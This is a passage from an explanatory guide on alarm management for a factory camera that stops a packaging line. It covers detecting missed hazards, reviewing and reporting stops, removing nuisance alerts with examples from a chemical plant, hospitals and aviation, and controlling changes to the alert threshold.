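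Missed hazards are harder to detect because they leave no stop to review. To find them, the team can review the situations that scored between 0.4 and 0.8, just below the strict threshold. There are about 18 of these a week, and they should contain three quarters of the missed hazards, or about eight a year. If the team instead watched 100 randomly chosen unflagged situations a week, it would find only about one missed hazard a year.

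That works only while dangerous situations still get fairly high scores. If drift has pushed them below 0.4, they will be lost among nearly a thousand others. The team should therefore repeat the staged hazards regularly, and after any change to the lighting, gloves or camera.

### Reviewing stops and reporting what they found

With about three hard stops a week, the team can review every one of them:

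1. Before releasing the line, the supervisor looks at the image and the machine and records what was there.
2. The supervisor marks the stop as true, false or unclear. "Unclear" matters because people who have to choose will tend to write "false" when they find nothing.
3. Someone from the team that maintains the camera finds the cause, such as a reflection from a particular window.
4. That person either fixes the cause or writes down why it will stay.
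5. The packers hear the result within a week.

The report to packers can be a few lines posted beside the machine: "Three stops last week. One was a sleeve near the rollers. Two were sunlight on the steel plate, which we have now painted." Packers who only see the line halt can't tell that anybody is working on the problem. They may also mistake a true stop for a false one, because sometimes only the person whose sleeve was near the rollers can see that the stop was justified.

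Packers should also be able to report back. If they think the camera is stopping for steam, they need someone to tell, and they should get an answer. The report should never name the person whose hand was in the way, or people will start hiding such cases.

### Removing useless alerts

A thorough clean-up removed many of the alarms at Solvay's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. Before that, Solvay engineers Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers report, operators had so many nuisance alarms that the alarm horn had stayed off since the plant was commissioned. Equipment sometimes shut down without anyone noticing, which interrupted production.

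| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms active at one time | Three to four pages | 10 to 12 |
| Alarm load | Not stated | 84% lower |
| Priorities | Most alarms "critical" by default | In line with the ISA-18.2 standard (about 5% high) |
| Alarm horn | Off | On |

The team and operators from every shift reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months. For each alarm, they recorded the likely cause, what would happen if nobody responded, what to do and how long operators had to do it. Every alarm had to require an action. They also made some alarms conditional, so that low pressure downstream of a pump no longer set off an alarm when the pump was switched off.

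Two meetings a month of at most 5.5 hours would leave about 26 seconds for each alarm, so the team presumably handled many of them in groups. The account comes from the company's own staff and gives no count of missed alarms or production stoppages before and after the change. It is good evidence that a plant can remove most of its alarm load, but weaker evidence that doing so made this plant safer.

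Scofield and colleagues prefer this full review to fixing only the worst alarms, which they consider reactive. But the Washington figures suggest that fixing those first can be a good start when a few devices cause most of the noise.

Removing an alert can also change what people do, so a team should measure that effect. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese university hospital that removed two pop-ups. One notified doctors that a drug was classed as "powerful", and the other warned that prescribing seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's payment. Together they had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month.

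Over the next year, prescriptions for powerful drugs did not jump, and their share then declined slightly. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. Takizawa and colleagues conclude that prescribing did not change significantly, but this rise was statistically significant, so the second pop-up may have had a small effect. They observed no harm to patients from the change. The other alerts were removed mainly so that doctors would read the remaining ones more carefully, but the study did not test whether they did.

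Temporarily muting an alert after it sounds is quicker than removing its cause, but can be dangerous. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled this practice, which many hospitals use, and found that it cut the AUROC to 0.53, almost no better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off false alerts earlier, so muting probably silenced alerts when they mattered most. A packaging team that muted its camera's alerts for an hour after each reflection would also risk silencing alerts it needed.

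People also have to agree on what makes an alert useless. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in October 2026 that aircraft maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk in systems that predict faults. Boeing points out that the industry has no standard for handling such alerts from start to finish, and that the parties may want different things. For example, an airline might call an alert false if its mechanics find nothing wrong, while the manufacturer might call it true if the part would have failed a month later. They can't calculate a predictive value together until they agree on which alerts count as false.

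### Controlling changes to the threshold

Anyone should be able to propose a new threshold, but changing it should take more than one person, because a production manager will be tempted to raise it when output is behind, and a safety manager to lower it after a scare. The person responsible for safety should decide whether to approve the change after hearing from the packers and the supervisor who will have to deal with the stops.

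The proposal should state how many false stops and missed hazards to expect at the new setting. If the control system stores every score, the team can work this out from last month's data without changing anything on the line. It should then run the new threshold silently alongside the old one for a few weeks. A temporary change needs an end date, after which the old setting returns unless someone renews the approval.

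Software updates need the same control because they can change the scores. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists changes to models, prompts, task instructions and permissions among the reasons to consider retesting an AI agent.

The pressure for more alerts is strongest after an incident. Adding an alert is a quick way to show action, while anyone who removes one may be blamed for the next accident. The burden of extra alerts is also spread out. At the Japanese hospital, departments separately added alerts to improve safety in their own areas, and all of these alerts went to the same doctors, who had no regular way to object.

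Suppose the packaging camera misses a hand that scored 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would have caught it and would catch about eight more hazards a year, but it would also raise false stops from two a week to 20. The team knew this when it chose the strict setting and expected about ten misses a year. One miss, however upsetting, is no reason to change the decision. Six known misses in three months would be a reason, because at the expected rate that would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

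Before adding an alert, the team should check whether an existing one already detected the hazard, as the Washington alarms did. If so, another alert will probably make matters worse. A new alert should have a named owner, a required action, an expected weekly count estimated from a silent run, and a date on which it lapses unless its results justify keeping it. If the new alert would exceed the alarm budget, the team has to remove another alert first or find more people to respond.
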